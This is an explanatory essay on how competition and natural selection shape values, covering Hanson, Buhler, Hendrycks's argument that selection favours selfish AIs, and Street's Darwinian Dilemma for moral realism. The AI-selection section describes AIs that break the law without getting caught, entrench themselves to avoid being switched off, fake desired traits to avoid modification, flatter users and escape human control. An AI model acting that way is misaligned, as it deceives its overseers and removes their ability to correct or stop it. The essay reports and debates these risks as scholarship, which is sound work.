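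He thinks that social control would not alter this result. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a world government decides who may have children, selection will favour those who gain influence over it. In each case, he expects people to treat obedience as a way of having more descendants. The result also holds if whole communities reproduce as units, since selection will then favour communities that value their own reproduction.

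Hanson also warns against mistaking the spread of one habit for evolutionary success. If someone makes the colour purple more popular, but the other traits that led her to promote it are disappearing, purple will eventually decline too. He applies the same reasoning to generosity. A person who builds a useful bridge instead of raising a family helps people now but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges.

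Hanson's argument is stronger on how our descendants will behave than on what they will want. A patient agent that ultimately wants paper clips could adopt "have as many descendants as possible for now" as a simple, explicit plan, and could adapt to new conditions just as well as an agent that wants descendants for their own sake. To rule out such agents, Hanson needs a disadvantage that affects only those with some further goal. The best candidate is the effort of keeping successors loyal to that goal, so his prediction is only as strong as the case for thinking that this effort will always be needed.

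Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks it would not be worth doing, because a civilisation that fixed its values in a changing universe would risk slow decay. In a later addition to the post, he allows that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them the agents who reproduce most might also promote other things we value. But he thinks the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain, and the equilibrium could drift.

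### Rivals who want the race itself

Some contests leave every competitor worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and two groups racing to settle the galaxy might burn fuel that both would rather keep. Rivals like these share an interest in a treaty, and better ways to verify compliance would make treaties easier to reach.

A treaty wouldn't restrain agents that value only growing and consuming as fast as they can. Writers on the far future sometimes compare such agents to locusts. On arriving in a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Agents that want to make paper clips would never do that, because they want the metal, and they could agree with agents that want happiness that neither side will. The locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. Other agents couldn't copy the locusts' strategy without destroying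 whatever they wanted the galaxy for.

Good values could be at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways too. People who refuse to lie or steal have fewer plans to choose from than liars and thieves. If the most effective plan involves tyranny or great suffering, people who object to these have a reason to avoid it that others lack. A group that cares about frail people has to put effort into protecting them. Some values may be easier to persuade others of. And agents that never ask whether a plan is wrong can act sooner, even on plans they would have rejected after some thought.

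These disadvantages depend on the opponent, which may have scruples or dependants of its own. Good values also have to compete only with values that somebody holds and has the power to act on, not with every possible set of values. A gradual shift towards locust-like values is a more plausible danger than somebody deliberately creating locusts. Agents that once wanted power for some purpose could come to want it for itself and do slightly better as a result.

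The damage would also depend on physics. Attackers would need a lot of resources to cross vast distances in space, so whoever reached a galaxy first might be able to defend it with a small part of its resources. The locusts would then keep only what they reached first. But if large structures in space were easy targets, everyone else would have to devote much of their resources to defence against an enemy that enjoys building weapons.

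A universe of locusts might still contain some value. The locusts would have to build spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and outcompete one another, so they would be intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They could also be as varied as the species in a forest. But they would have no reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help or harm them, and they would still fight wars.

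To prevent this, governments could limit competition by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or by restricting space settlement, population growth and weapons building. But a single group that escaped these limits might outcompete the rest. And a body strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer could become a tyranny, or could also stop harmless newcomers and useful discoveries. A narrow ban on the most destructive values would carry less of this risk than Hanson's complete halt to evolution. Somebody would still have to decide which values were destructive enough to ban, and groups would have reason to compete for that power.

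### Could competition produce good values?

Natural selection is a long and severe competition, and it produced animals that play, make friends and love their young. Optimists about competition take this as evidence that competition doesn't always destroy what we care about. They also point out that it doesn't always produce uniformity. Plankton compete intensely for light and nutrients in water that is much the same over large areas, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each species also creates opportunities for others, and predators and parasites gain the most by specialising in the most common one.

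On this view, many human values are solutions to problems of cooperation. People who work as a group can defeat people who fight alone, as long as they can deal with cheats. Anger makes people punish cheating, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Ideas such as duty and justice sum up what earlier generations learned about living together, in a form children can learn. Other competitors, including AIs, might arrive at similar solutions if they faced the same problems.

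The optimists also think that a rest from competition would do less for good values than people hope. Where selection is weak, values drift, and most random changes would not be improvements by anyone's standards. Their argument depends on conditions that AIs might not meet:

| Condition | Why it matters | What could be different among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | No agent can ignore a coalition of the others | One AI could be stronger than all the rest together |
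| Gains from cooperation | Agents with nothing to gain from each other have no reason to cooperate | AIs with a single goal each would have less to trade than people, who want many things |
| Cheating that others can deter | Values such as honesty help to keep cheating rare | AIs that could read each other's minds might have no need of such values |
| Memory and reputation | Good behaviour pays if others will remember it | AIs could remember more, for longer |
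| Good communication | Agents have to be able to make agreements | AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save working out every case | A powerful enough AI could work out when stealing pays |

The equal-power condition resembles Goertzel's claim that ethics is an attractor only among agents of similar ability. Memory and reputation are familiar conditions from the theory of repeated games. The condition about computing power is less obvious and more troubling, because it implies that some of our moral rules exist only because we can't calculate well enough to do without them.

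AIs could meet some of these conditions better than people do, and might cooperate on a far larger scale. The rulers of ancient empires had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send copies of itself. Separate AIs might also merge into one mind. If they joined voluntarily, the merged mind's values would have to appeal to all of them, much as liberal societies attract people with different beliefs by letting them disagree. But each party's influence over those values might be proportional to the resources it brought, which would leave people who brought nothing with no say.

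Critics of this argument distinguish between caring about a friend and finding friendship useful. If an AI is friendly only because friendliness has been useful so far, it can drop the habit when conditions change, as quickly as a child stops asking her parents for lifts once she can drive. Human affection is more durable because evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake. A sufficiently strategic AI could get the benefits of cooperation, curiosity or play without valuing any of them for its own sake. Competition might therefore remove love and friendship even if it preserved the behaviour we associate with them.

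The other main objection is that the cooperation could leave humans out. Companies have reputations, keep contracts and form alliances, but a world containing only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. Humans cooperate on an enormous scale, and this has done little for most other animals. Unlike humans, an AI also has an alternative to making friends, because it can run more copies of itself when it acquires more computer chips.

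Evolution might also have produced quite different social feelings, even in animals that needed to cooperate, just as it produced very different legs in crabs and mice. Humanity, the optimists' example, shows that competition can produce values we recognise as good, and the more careful optimists claim no more than that. But humanity is a single example, and we recognise its values as good partly because the same competition shaped us. The argument is more reassuring about how AIs would treat each other than about how they would treat us, because it applies to us only while we have something to offer them or enough power to resist.

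### Would followers of the moral truth fall behind?

Suppose that there is a moral truth, and that some future civilisation discovers it. Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, argues that we still shouldn't expect the future to follow it. For agents to do what is objectively best, he says, seven things all have to be true:

1. There is a moral truth.
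2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
3. The agents find something that they take to be the moral truth.
4. They accept it, however strange it seems.
5. It really is the moral truth.
6. They succeed in acting on it.
7. They never drift away from it.

If each of these had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be about 21 per cent. But the argument is less damaging than this makes it look. A commenter on the post objected that people who fall short of several of these conditions are still sometimes influenced by moral facts, if there are any. A civilisation that acted on the moral truth imperfectly, or for only a million years, could still do a lot of good.

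Buhler's other argument is about competition. He imagines that Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which tells it to increase something good and reduce something bad, while France only wants to occupy as much of space as it can. The Danes have to divide their resources between expanding and making sure that their colonies will do more good than harm, while the French can put everything into ships and weapons. The Danes might even decide to stay at home because a war with France would be so terrible. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler argues more generally that some values are better suited than others to a race for space, so, other things being equal, we should expect to find them more often among the civilisations that expand most.

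The Danes' difficulty comes from caring about consequences that the French ignore. Many moral theories would create the same difficulty, but not all. If the moral truth were that more life is always better, its followers would be well suited to colonising. Buhler doubts that the moral truth happens to favour expansion in this way, and sees no reason why a theory's truth should make it competitive.

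One published reply to him is that he combines two kinds of selection that interfere with each other. He expects whole civilisations to expand as fast as they can, and also expects the members of each civilisation to compete hard with one another. But any resources the members use to fight each other can't be used to build ships. Being good at outgrowing neighbours, as cancer cells are, also doesn't make a group able to build spaceships. If civilisations compete mainly with each other, the successful ones will have to restrain selfishness among their own members.

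The same reply points out that few people in a very large civilisation would live on its frontier. If the civilisation fills a sphere and the frontier is the outer 1 per cent of the radius, the frontier contains only about 3 per cent of the volume. People in the interior may be descended from fast expanders, but they no longer gain anything from expanding fast. If values never change, the interior will be only as expansionist as the most expansionist of the original colonists, who might not have been very expansionist. If values change easily, ruthless agents might lead the expansion while selection in the interior favoured long survival and economical use of materials. The Danes might do reasonably well under those conditions, though the reply gives no reason to think that moral truth would be an advantage there.

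Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI, raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He suggested that a civilisation may need to be good at philosophy, and generally willing to act on what it learns from it, to become truly powerful. The West got logic and some of the foundations of science from philosophy, and the same skill might lead a civilisation to moral truths. Buhler admitted that he hadn't seriously considered this and that it changed his mind to some extent, but he thought Dai's suggestion would require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. Another commenter noted that the West's rise to power involved genocide and colonial conquest. Science certainly helped the West win wars, but cases in which a moral discovery did so are much harder to find.

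### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection could act on AI systems before anyone settles space. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, or soon will. The systems differ, developers base new ones on earlier ones, and some designs spread more than others. He concludes that the most influential future AIs are likely to be selfish.

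Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if it behaves in ways that increase the spread of its own information, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A lion that was kind to all cubs would leave fewer of its own. The lions don't have to understand this, and neither would an AI that spread by replacing human workers.

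He expects competition between companies and between countries to have the same effect. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Firms that do well will expand, and others will copy them. An AI deeply embedded in a firm's daily work is also more likely to last than one the firm can easily switch off. As people hand over more decisions to save time and money, AIs may begin to design their own successors, and human intentions will matter less with each generation.

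Hendrycks then argues that each of the usual explanations of cooperation might not extend to cooperation between AIs and humans. AIs have a reason to return favours only while humans can do them favours worth having. Selection for helping relatives would make AIs favour one another, since humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Competition between groups favours mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans contribute something that additional AIs would not.

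AIs might instead become moral by reasoning, but Hendrycks thinks we could rely on this only if three conditions held. Moral claims would have to be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones would have to be good for humans when AIs act on them, and AIs that knew them would have to follow them. He thinks any of these is possible, but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three. For example, an AI that became convinced of utilitarianism might decide that replacing people with more efficient digital minds would create more pleasure.

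Hendrycks proposes defences including better training goals, internal checks that work like a conscience, and groups of cooperative AIs that restrain other AIs. He expects each defence to have gaps, so he recommends using several at once.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet those conditions too, but breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. The conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, while selection by people produces whatever traits they want. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of establishing natural selection in a broad sense that includes dog breeding, then drawing a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

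They think AI development resembles breeding, since people choose which systems to develop, release and retire. Companies also borrow ideas from their competitors' systems, and engineers make large changes on purpose, whereas evolution mostly works through small accidental changes that parents pass to offspring. None of this makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AIs for their ability to kill.

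Commercial competition might still produce AIs that nobody wants, but Boudry and Friederich point out that it doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses, can fail in many ways, and even its makers don't fully understand it. Breeders produced tame animals without understanding heredity, but breeding has also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

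The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that natural selection makes selfish AI the default, but it is less reassuring about what human selection will produce. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but people training an AI can reward it only for what looks right to them. As Hendrycks warns, they may therefore select for systems that merely appear useful or that tell users what they want to hear. Customers notice when planes crash, but they might not notice an AI's flattery, and the harm might fall on someone else.

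An AI might also realise which traits its makers were selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would pretend only if it were already selfish, so this can't explain where selfishness comes from. But an AI with almost any goal could have a reason to avoid being changed, since it would be less likely to achieve that goal afterwards. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as outside the scope of their paper. It doesn't support Hendrycks's claim that evolution is the source of the problem, but it does mean that much of the danger remains even if that claim is wrong.

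If AIs escaped human control, like domestic animals going feral, and copied themselves without supervision while competing for money and computing power, Boudry and Friederich would expect much the same dangers as Hendrycks. They disagree with him about how likely competition is to produce this outcome. Even while people still choose which AIs to develop, competition can leave them little choice, just as a farmer may need the fiercest dog in the valley to keep his sheep.

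Boudry and Friederich add that superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. If there were several, competition would continue, because the plans that worked best would still spread. These AIs would also have to make sure that their successors shared their values, and AIs that skipped this step might spread fastest.

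## What is the Darwinian Dilemma?

Anyone who finds a universe of locusts appalling is judging it with values that selection helped to shape. Creatures with a different evolutionary history might admire it. Street turned this kind of thought into an argument against moral realism. She asked how the independent moral truths that realists believe in are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped what people value. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

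1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. According to realists, some truths about value don't depend on what anyone values.
3. Either selection's influence on our values has no relation to those truths, or it has some relation to them.
4. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
5. If it has some relation, our ancestors must have left more descendants partly because they grasped those truths.
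6. Biology offers a better explanation of our values than that.

Street concludes that realists can't reconcile their view with evolutionary biology. The two possibilities in the third step are the "horns" of her dilemma.

The argument does not strictly disprove realism, because someone could accept the fourth step and still believe that there are moral truths about which people are almost entirely mistaken. Street thinks that position is so far-fetched that it would be more reasonable to give up realism.

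Her argument concerns all truths about what is good and what anyone has a reason to do, not just moral truths. It applies to "you have a reason to see a dentist" as well as "slavery is wrong". She calls all such judgements evaluative.

### How selection shaped what people value

Some values are fatal. A creature that took danger as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and one that took kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young. Such creatures would leave few descendants, so their values would soon disappear. Street therefore expects selection to have favoured certain evaluative judgements over others, and she lists six that people make in very different times and places. Each has an opposite that people could make but rarely do:

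| Common judgement | Its inversion |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a member of your family, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| We have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers | We have greater obligations to complete strangers |
| If someone has treated you well, that is a reason to treat them well | It is a reason to harm them |
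| If someone is altruistic, that is a reason to admire and reward them | It is a reason to condemn and punish them |
| If someone has deliberately harmed you, that is a reason to shun them or seek their punishment | It is a reason to seek their company and reward them |

The evolutionary explanation of the first judgement is obvious. Street explains the two about families by kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, and the last three by reciprocal altruism, in which individuals benefit from helping others because those others help them in return. She points out that if the inversions had been the common judgements, that would have been powerful evidence that selection had little influence on human values.

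Her other evidence comes from chimpanzees. They seem to feel drawn to protect themselves and help their offspring, much as people do. They also seem to feel that grooming, shared food or support in a struggle over rank calls for similar help in return. Street accepts that these claims need more testing, but thinks the overlap with human values is too great to ignore.

Street thinks selection influenced our judgements only indirectly, through unreflective tendencies that existed long before anybody could put a judgement into words or question it. Culture can lead people far from these tendencies, and people can choose to resist them on reflection. Street suggests that selection favoured flexibility above all. Her premise is that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too, in roughly corresponding ways.

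Three imaginary cases illustrate this. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men would often feel that they should kill other men's children, and women would not hold it against them. If humans were more like bonobos, they would feel drawn to sex with many partners in all sorts of circumstances. If they were more like social insects, they would devote themselves to the community and care about their own survival only as far as it was useful to everyone else. A lion-like philosopher might still argue against infanticide, but nearly all her readers would have the opposite intuition.

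Street cautions that her argument shows at most what would follow if the evolutionary facts were roughly as she supposes. She is sceptical about the details but confident about the outline. She also warns against assuming that every common trait exists because selection favoured it.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes the outline as well, and suggests that Street may have chosen examples that suit her. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that men and women deserve equal treatment or that eating meat is wrong, and it is hard to see how these beliefs would help anyone reproduce. Other beliefs might help but are not widespread, such as the belief that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren. Even common judgements vary in their details. Nearly every society forbids some kinds of harm, but societies disagree about who is protected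 and when. In experiments where people divide money, what they offer and accept also differs a great deal between societies.

The same paper objects that models of kin selection and reciprocal altruism explain behaviour, not beliefs. A bird can feed its chicks without judging that it should. The paper also argues that a very general norm could be universal without genetic influence. For example, people everywhere may cover their heads in strong sun because intelligent creatures with the same problem tend to find the same solution.

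These objections weaken the claim that selection explains particular moral codes more than they weaken Street's claim about what would have happened if our basic tendencies had been different. Whether something solves a problem depends on what those facing the problem want, and lion-like creatures would probably not have wanted what we do. The survey of 60 societies by Curry and his colleagues also suggests that approval of helping relatives and returning favours is about as widespread as Street supposes, though it doesn't establish why.

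### If evolution and moral truth are unrelated

Suppose a realist says that selection's influence on our values had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. On this view, selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them reproduce, and those values would match the independent moral truths only by coincidence.

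To get an idea of how much luck this could require, suppose that exactly one judgement in each row of the table above is true, and that selection was as likely to favour the false one as the true one. The chance that it favoured the true one in all six rows is 1 in 64. With twenty such pairs, it would be about 1 in a million. Street thinks the real odds are even worse, because there are far more conceivable judgements than the common ones and their opposites.

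The calculation treats the pairs as independent and both judgements in each pair as real possibilities. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, notes that some realists reject the second assumption because they think many of the judgements Street imagines make no sense. He adds that realists can't simply assert that our judgements match the true ones, since that is what Street asks them to explain.

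A realist might reply that rational reflection may have corrected for the influence of selection. People have argued about values for thousands of years and changed many of them, rather than just acting on the tendencies they inherited.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly influenced our values, but denies that it gives us an independent check on them. People can test an evaluative judgement only against other evaluative judgements, together with the facts. For example, someone may give up the belief that foreigners matter less because she believes that suffering is equally bad whoever feels it. But evolution influenced all her values, including those she uses to criticise the rest. If most of them are off track, the ones she uses to correct the others are probably off track too.

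Philosophers descended from something like ants might begin with the judgement that an individual matters only as part of its colony. They could remove inconsistencies by reflecting, and perhaps conclude that other colonies matter as much as their own, but they might never conclude that an individual has rights against its colony. If there is an independent truth about such rights, then either they or we are wrong, and more reflection of the same kind might not reveal which.

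This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reflection alone can rescue realism, but it depends on the claim that most of our starting judgements are off track. If a fair number of them were true, comparing them with the others could expose some of the errors, as comparing witness statements can expose a lie when most of the witnesses are honest. The realist therefore needs a reason to trust some of the judgements that reflection starts from.

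### If selection favoured the truth

Street thinks realists do better to say that selection and moral truth are related in some way. Most of us believe that many of our values are correct, and selection influenced many of those values. It would be strange if this overlap had no explanation.

The obvious explanation, which Street calls the tracking account, is that evolution favoured certain judgements because they were true and it was useful to know the truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that humans may have evolved the ability to respond to reasons much as cheetahs evolved speed and giraffes long necks. On this view, most people believe that they should care for their children because it is true that they should, and because ancestors who recognised this did better than those who didn't.

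The tracking account is a hypothesis about how humans evolved, so it competes with other such hypotheses. Street proposes a rival, the adaptive link account, on which the judgements spread because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that left more descendants. A Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it, and a hand pulls back from a hot surface. The judgement "she helped me, so I should help her" similarly links a circumstance to a useful response. Street thinks such judgements serve the same function as reflexes, although judgements are conscious and people can revise them.

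On the adaptive link account, our ancestors could still have been good at discovering facts. To return a favour, for example, they had to know who had done it. Street argues that judging that they should return it was a further step, and that this judgement didn't have to be true to be useful.

She argues that her account is better in three ways: it is simpler, it is clearer and it explains more.

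An evolutionary explanation of our values is simpler if it doesn't include independent truths about value. Parents who thought they should feed their children usually fed them, and children who ate were more likely to survive. Adding that the parents were right doesn't help explain why those children survived. Realists may have other grounds for believing in moral truths, but this explanation doesn't seem to need such truths.

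The adaptive link account is clearer because the tracking account doesn't explain how knowing a moral truth would have helped anyone. Knowing about a nearby fire is useful because fire burns people. But many truths are useless to an animal. Most organisms, for example, would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and would waste energy on the organs needed to do so. Moral truths, as non-naturalists understand them, can't harm anyone the way fire can. The tracking account also gives moral facts a causal role, which non-naturalists deny they have. Moral naturalists can answer this objection more easily because their moral facts can have effects, though Street thinks her dilemma also applies to genuinely realist versions of naturalism.

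The example of fire also shows why Street's argument doesn't undermine science. Any good explanation of why it was useful to believe in fires and predators will refer to real ones. Scientists also test some judgements against others, but they can start from factual judgements that were useful because they were roughly accurate.

Finally, Street argues that the adaptive link account explains more:

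| What needs explaining | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Most people think they should care for their children | It is true, and knowing it was useful | Parents who thought so raised more children |
| People tend to think that outsiders matter less | No explanation, if outsiders matter just as much | The tendency directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it |
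| People don't think that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It is not a reason | Screaming at purple things would have been useless |

The tracking account also doesn't explain why the supposed truths about our own survival, our children and returning favours coincide with what selection would have led us to believe anyway. On the adaptive link account, judgements about these different matters all prompted behaviour that helped people reproduce.

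A defender of the tracking account could reply that a generally accurate ability can still make mistakes. Eyesight tracks the world even though the Moon looks larger near the horizon, so perhaps moral judgement tracks the truth even though people are biased against outsiders. This is a fair reply to the outsider example alone. But we can explain how light from objects reaches the eye, and then investigate where the process goes wrong. Defenders of the tracking account have no comparable explanation of how our ancestors detected moral truths, so they can't say when to expect moral judgement to be accurate.

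### Is there a third option?

Street thinks realists have no other options. If selection didn't push people towards the independent truths, it pushed them away from those truths or in some unrelated direction. Either way, it distorted their judgements, which could then match the truths only by coincidence. The only alternative she sees is that truths about value depend on our attitudes, in which case it is no surprise that the two match. She accepts this herself, but it means giving up realism. Many realists think she has overlooked other explanations of the match, so this step is among the most disputed in the argument.

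One apparent way out of the dilemma is to treat moral insight as a by-product of other abilities. Understanding the stars didn't help our ancestors have more children, but people can do astrophysics because they have other abilities that did. Perhaps people can grasp moral truths for a similar reason.

Street responds by asking whether the ability that evolution favoured had anything to do with moral truth. If not, people acquired moral insight by an extraordinary accident. By-products are common in evolution, but it would be incredible if something as complex and specialised as the human eye had arisen in its present form as a by-product of selection for something else. She thinks the same is true of an ability to grasp independent moral truths.

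If the ability did have something to do with moral truth, it presumably included a basic grasp of such truths, just as astrophysics grew out of a basic grasp of the physical world. The realist then has to explain where that grasp came from, and again must choose between luck and tracking. The realist can't avoid this choice by supposing that a crude moral sense arose by chance and selection then improved it, because the improvement would still be tracking.

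The comparison with the eye assumes that moral insight requires a specialised ability. The comparison looks weaker if general intelligence is enough, as it seems to be for advanced mathematics. But Street could answer that reasoning about values needs evaluative starting points, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. The by-product reply would then have the same gap as the appeal to reflection.

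### Is pain an exception?

Pain is perhaps the most tempting example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. There is an obvious evolutionary reason why animals feel it when they are injured. A realist could therefore say that selection led us to recognise at least one independent truth about value. Street discusses the simplest version of this truth, that a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it.

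Her reply is another dilemma, about whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain. She suggests that a sensation is pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it as a reason to do whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it, so on this definition they are no longer in pain.

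If the realist rejects the definition, then a person could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient whose medicine makes him like the sensation in an injured leg. He has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is much less plausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it when he enjoys it. If the realist insists that it does, the original dilemma returns. An animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, so selection would have led us to think such sensations bad whether or not they were.

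If the realist accepts the definition, the badness of pain depends partly on the sufferer's reaction against it. That reaction is an evaluative attitude, so Street concludes that pain is not bad independently of all our attitudes. She thinks a similar argument works for pleasure.

Street's own account of realism leaves this last step open to an objection. On that account, realists can allow that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, as long as it didn't depend on anyone's view of him. A realist could likewise hold that every creature has a reason to end a sensation it hates, and that this general truth doesn't depend on anyone's accepting it. The creature's hatred would then be one of the facts the general truth is about. To answer this, Street would have to apply the Darwinian Dilemma to the general truth and ask how evolved creatures came to know it.

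### How much depends on Darwin?

Street writes that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any other cause of our values could replace natural selection in the argument if it met two conditions. First, its influence would have to be so large that treating it as a distortion would cast doubt on most of our values. Second, some other scientific explanation of that influence would have to be better than the explanation that it tracked the truth.

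This matters because culture may have shaped the content of morality more than genes did. According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, most scientists and philosophers who study the subject think so, partly because moral attitudes can change much faster than natural selection works. Street could say that culture created the same problem for realists.

But her argument works less well if the cause of our moral beliefs is culture. People learn from others who seem knowledgeable, and compare what they learn with evidence and with their other beliefs. Such social learning gave us science and technology, so it may sometimes lead people towards moral truth too. Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values relies on a similar hope.

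Hopster therefore advises opponents of realism to use history as well as biology. Even if natural selection can't explain why people turned against slavery, the best historical explanation might not mention independent moral truths either. Cofnas attempts such an explanation, based on self-interest, safety and empathy. If it succeeds, the parts of morality that evolutionary biology can't explain will give realists little defence.

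Street could also keep her argument conditional, claiming only that evolution would undermine realism if it had shaped our values in a certain way. The argument would then be less of a threat, because a realist could wait for evidence that evolution had done so. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, thinks that philosophers who argue in this way have not done enough to make their accounts of moral evolution plausible.

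### How does Joyce's argument differ?

The philosopher Richard Joyce made the other leading argument of this kind in his book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Street asks why people value some things and not others, whereas Joyce asks why they think in moral terms at all. Cooperation usually benefits people in the long run, but cheating is often tempting in the moment. Joyce suggests that natural selection gave humans a conscience because people who think of cooperation as a duty are better at resisting the temptation. In *Précis of The Evolution of Morality*, he says that he only provisionally supports the idea that morality is a distinct adaptation. One difficulty is that people also have to resist temptation when they store food for the winter, so it isn't clear why cooperation would need a special mechanism.

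The two also draw different conclusions. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, and supports this with a comparison that Sinclair examines in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. You should no longer trust the belief unless you find other evidence for it, although the discovery doesn't make it false. Joyce thinks that learning about the evolution of morality should have the same effect on our moral beliefs, because the evolutionary explanation doesn't require them to be true.

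In a later paper, *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) describes the most promising argument of this type as a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof. In a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Debunking and Dispensability*, Joyce says that we might ordinarily give our moral beliefs the benefit of the doubt, but that they lose it once we have a well-supported account of their origin that never assumes their truth.

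Street also thinks that evolution would undermine most of our evaluative judgements if realism were true. She takes this as a reason to reject realism and keep the judgements. On her view, the pill is a poor comparison because what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, unlike the result of the Battle of Waterloo.

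## How do moral realists answer the dilemma?

Street would give up realism to save our moral judgements. Realists want to keep both, so they need to explain why creatures shaped by natural selection would end up believing moral truths that had no part in shaping them. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the strongest version of the challenge is to explain the correlation between people's moral beliefs and the moral truths, which realists think match far more often than chance would predict.

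The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes three ways to explain why two sets of facts match. One may cause the other, as heat causes the reading on a thermometer, one may constitute the other, or something else may bear on both. Enoch can't use the first explanation, because as a non-naturalist he can't say that moral facts cause beliefs. He can't use the second either, because as a realist he can't say that beliefs constitute moral facts. The third can explain why two clocks in different towns agree although neither affects the other, since someone may have set them by the same signal. Philosophers call an answer of this kind a third-factor reply, or a pre-established harmony.

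### Something that explains both

Enoch's third factor is the value of survival. He assumes that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. Selection spreads habits of judgement that help creatures survive and reproduce, such as parents' tendency to believe that they should feed their children. If survival is good, feeding the children does some good, so the belief is likely to be true. Selection could therefore lead parents to a true belief without their having to detect its truth.

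But a belief can help its holder's descendants survive without being true. A man who thinks he should kill other men's children may leave more descendants than his rivals. Enoch's assumption implies that the survival of this man's descendants is good in some way, but not that his belief is true. Enoch's reply therefore explains at most a rough match between belief and truth, which people would have to improve by reflection. The match also depends partly on luck, because selection would have promoted survival just as strongly if survival had been worthless.

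Erik Wielenberg's third factor is the human mind. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he relies on the widely accepted claim that if rights exist, every creature with certain mental abilities, such as reason, has them. Those abilities also allow a creature to believe that it has rights. So if rights exist, anyone who thinks "I have rights" is correct, whatever caused the thought, much as anyone who thinks "I can think" is correct.

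This guarantee covers very little. A king who believes he has a right to enslave his subjects also has the relevant abilities, but they don't make his belief true. We also can't use Wielenberg's argument to determine whether a baby, who can't yet reason, has rights.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune tries to avoid assuming any moral truth. He considers the claim that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad, and argues that the dilemma fails against realism whether or not this claim is true.

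Suppose pleasure is good. Our ancestors pursued what they enjoyed. Those who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and the respect of their group pursued these things harder and left more offspring, who inherited their tastes. People also tend to think that what they enjoy is good. Selection therefore led people to value certain things by making those things pleasant, which also made them good, so nobody had to detect a value that was already there. If humans had evolved to enjoy chewing bark, they would have thought that chewing bark was good for them, and they would have been right.

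Now suppose the claim is false. Then the pain of a hammer blow would usually be no reason to avoid it, and relief from a headache would usually be no reason to take an aspirin. Many of our beliefs about value would be false, whatever had caused them. Skarsaune accepts that evolution would then have led us badly astray, but he thinks this is no objection to realism, because in that case we really would be badly mistaken.

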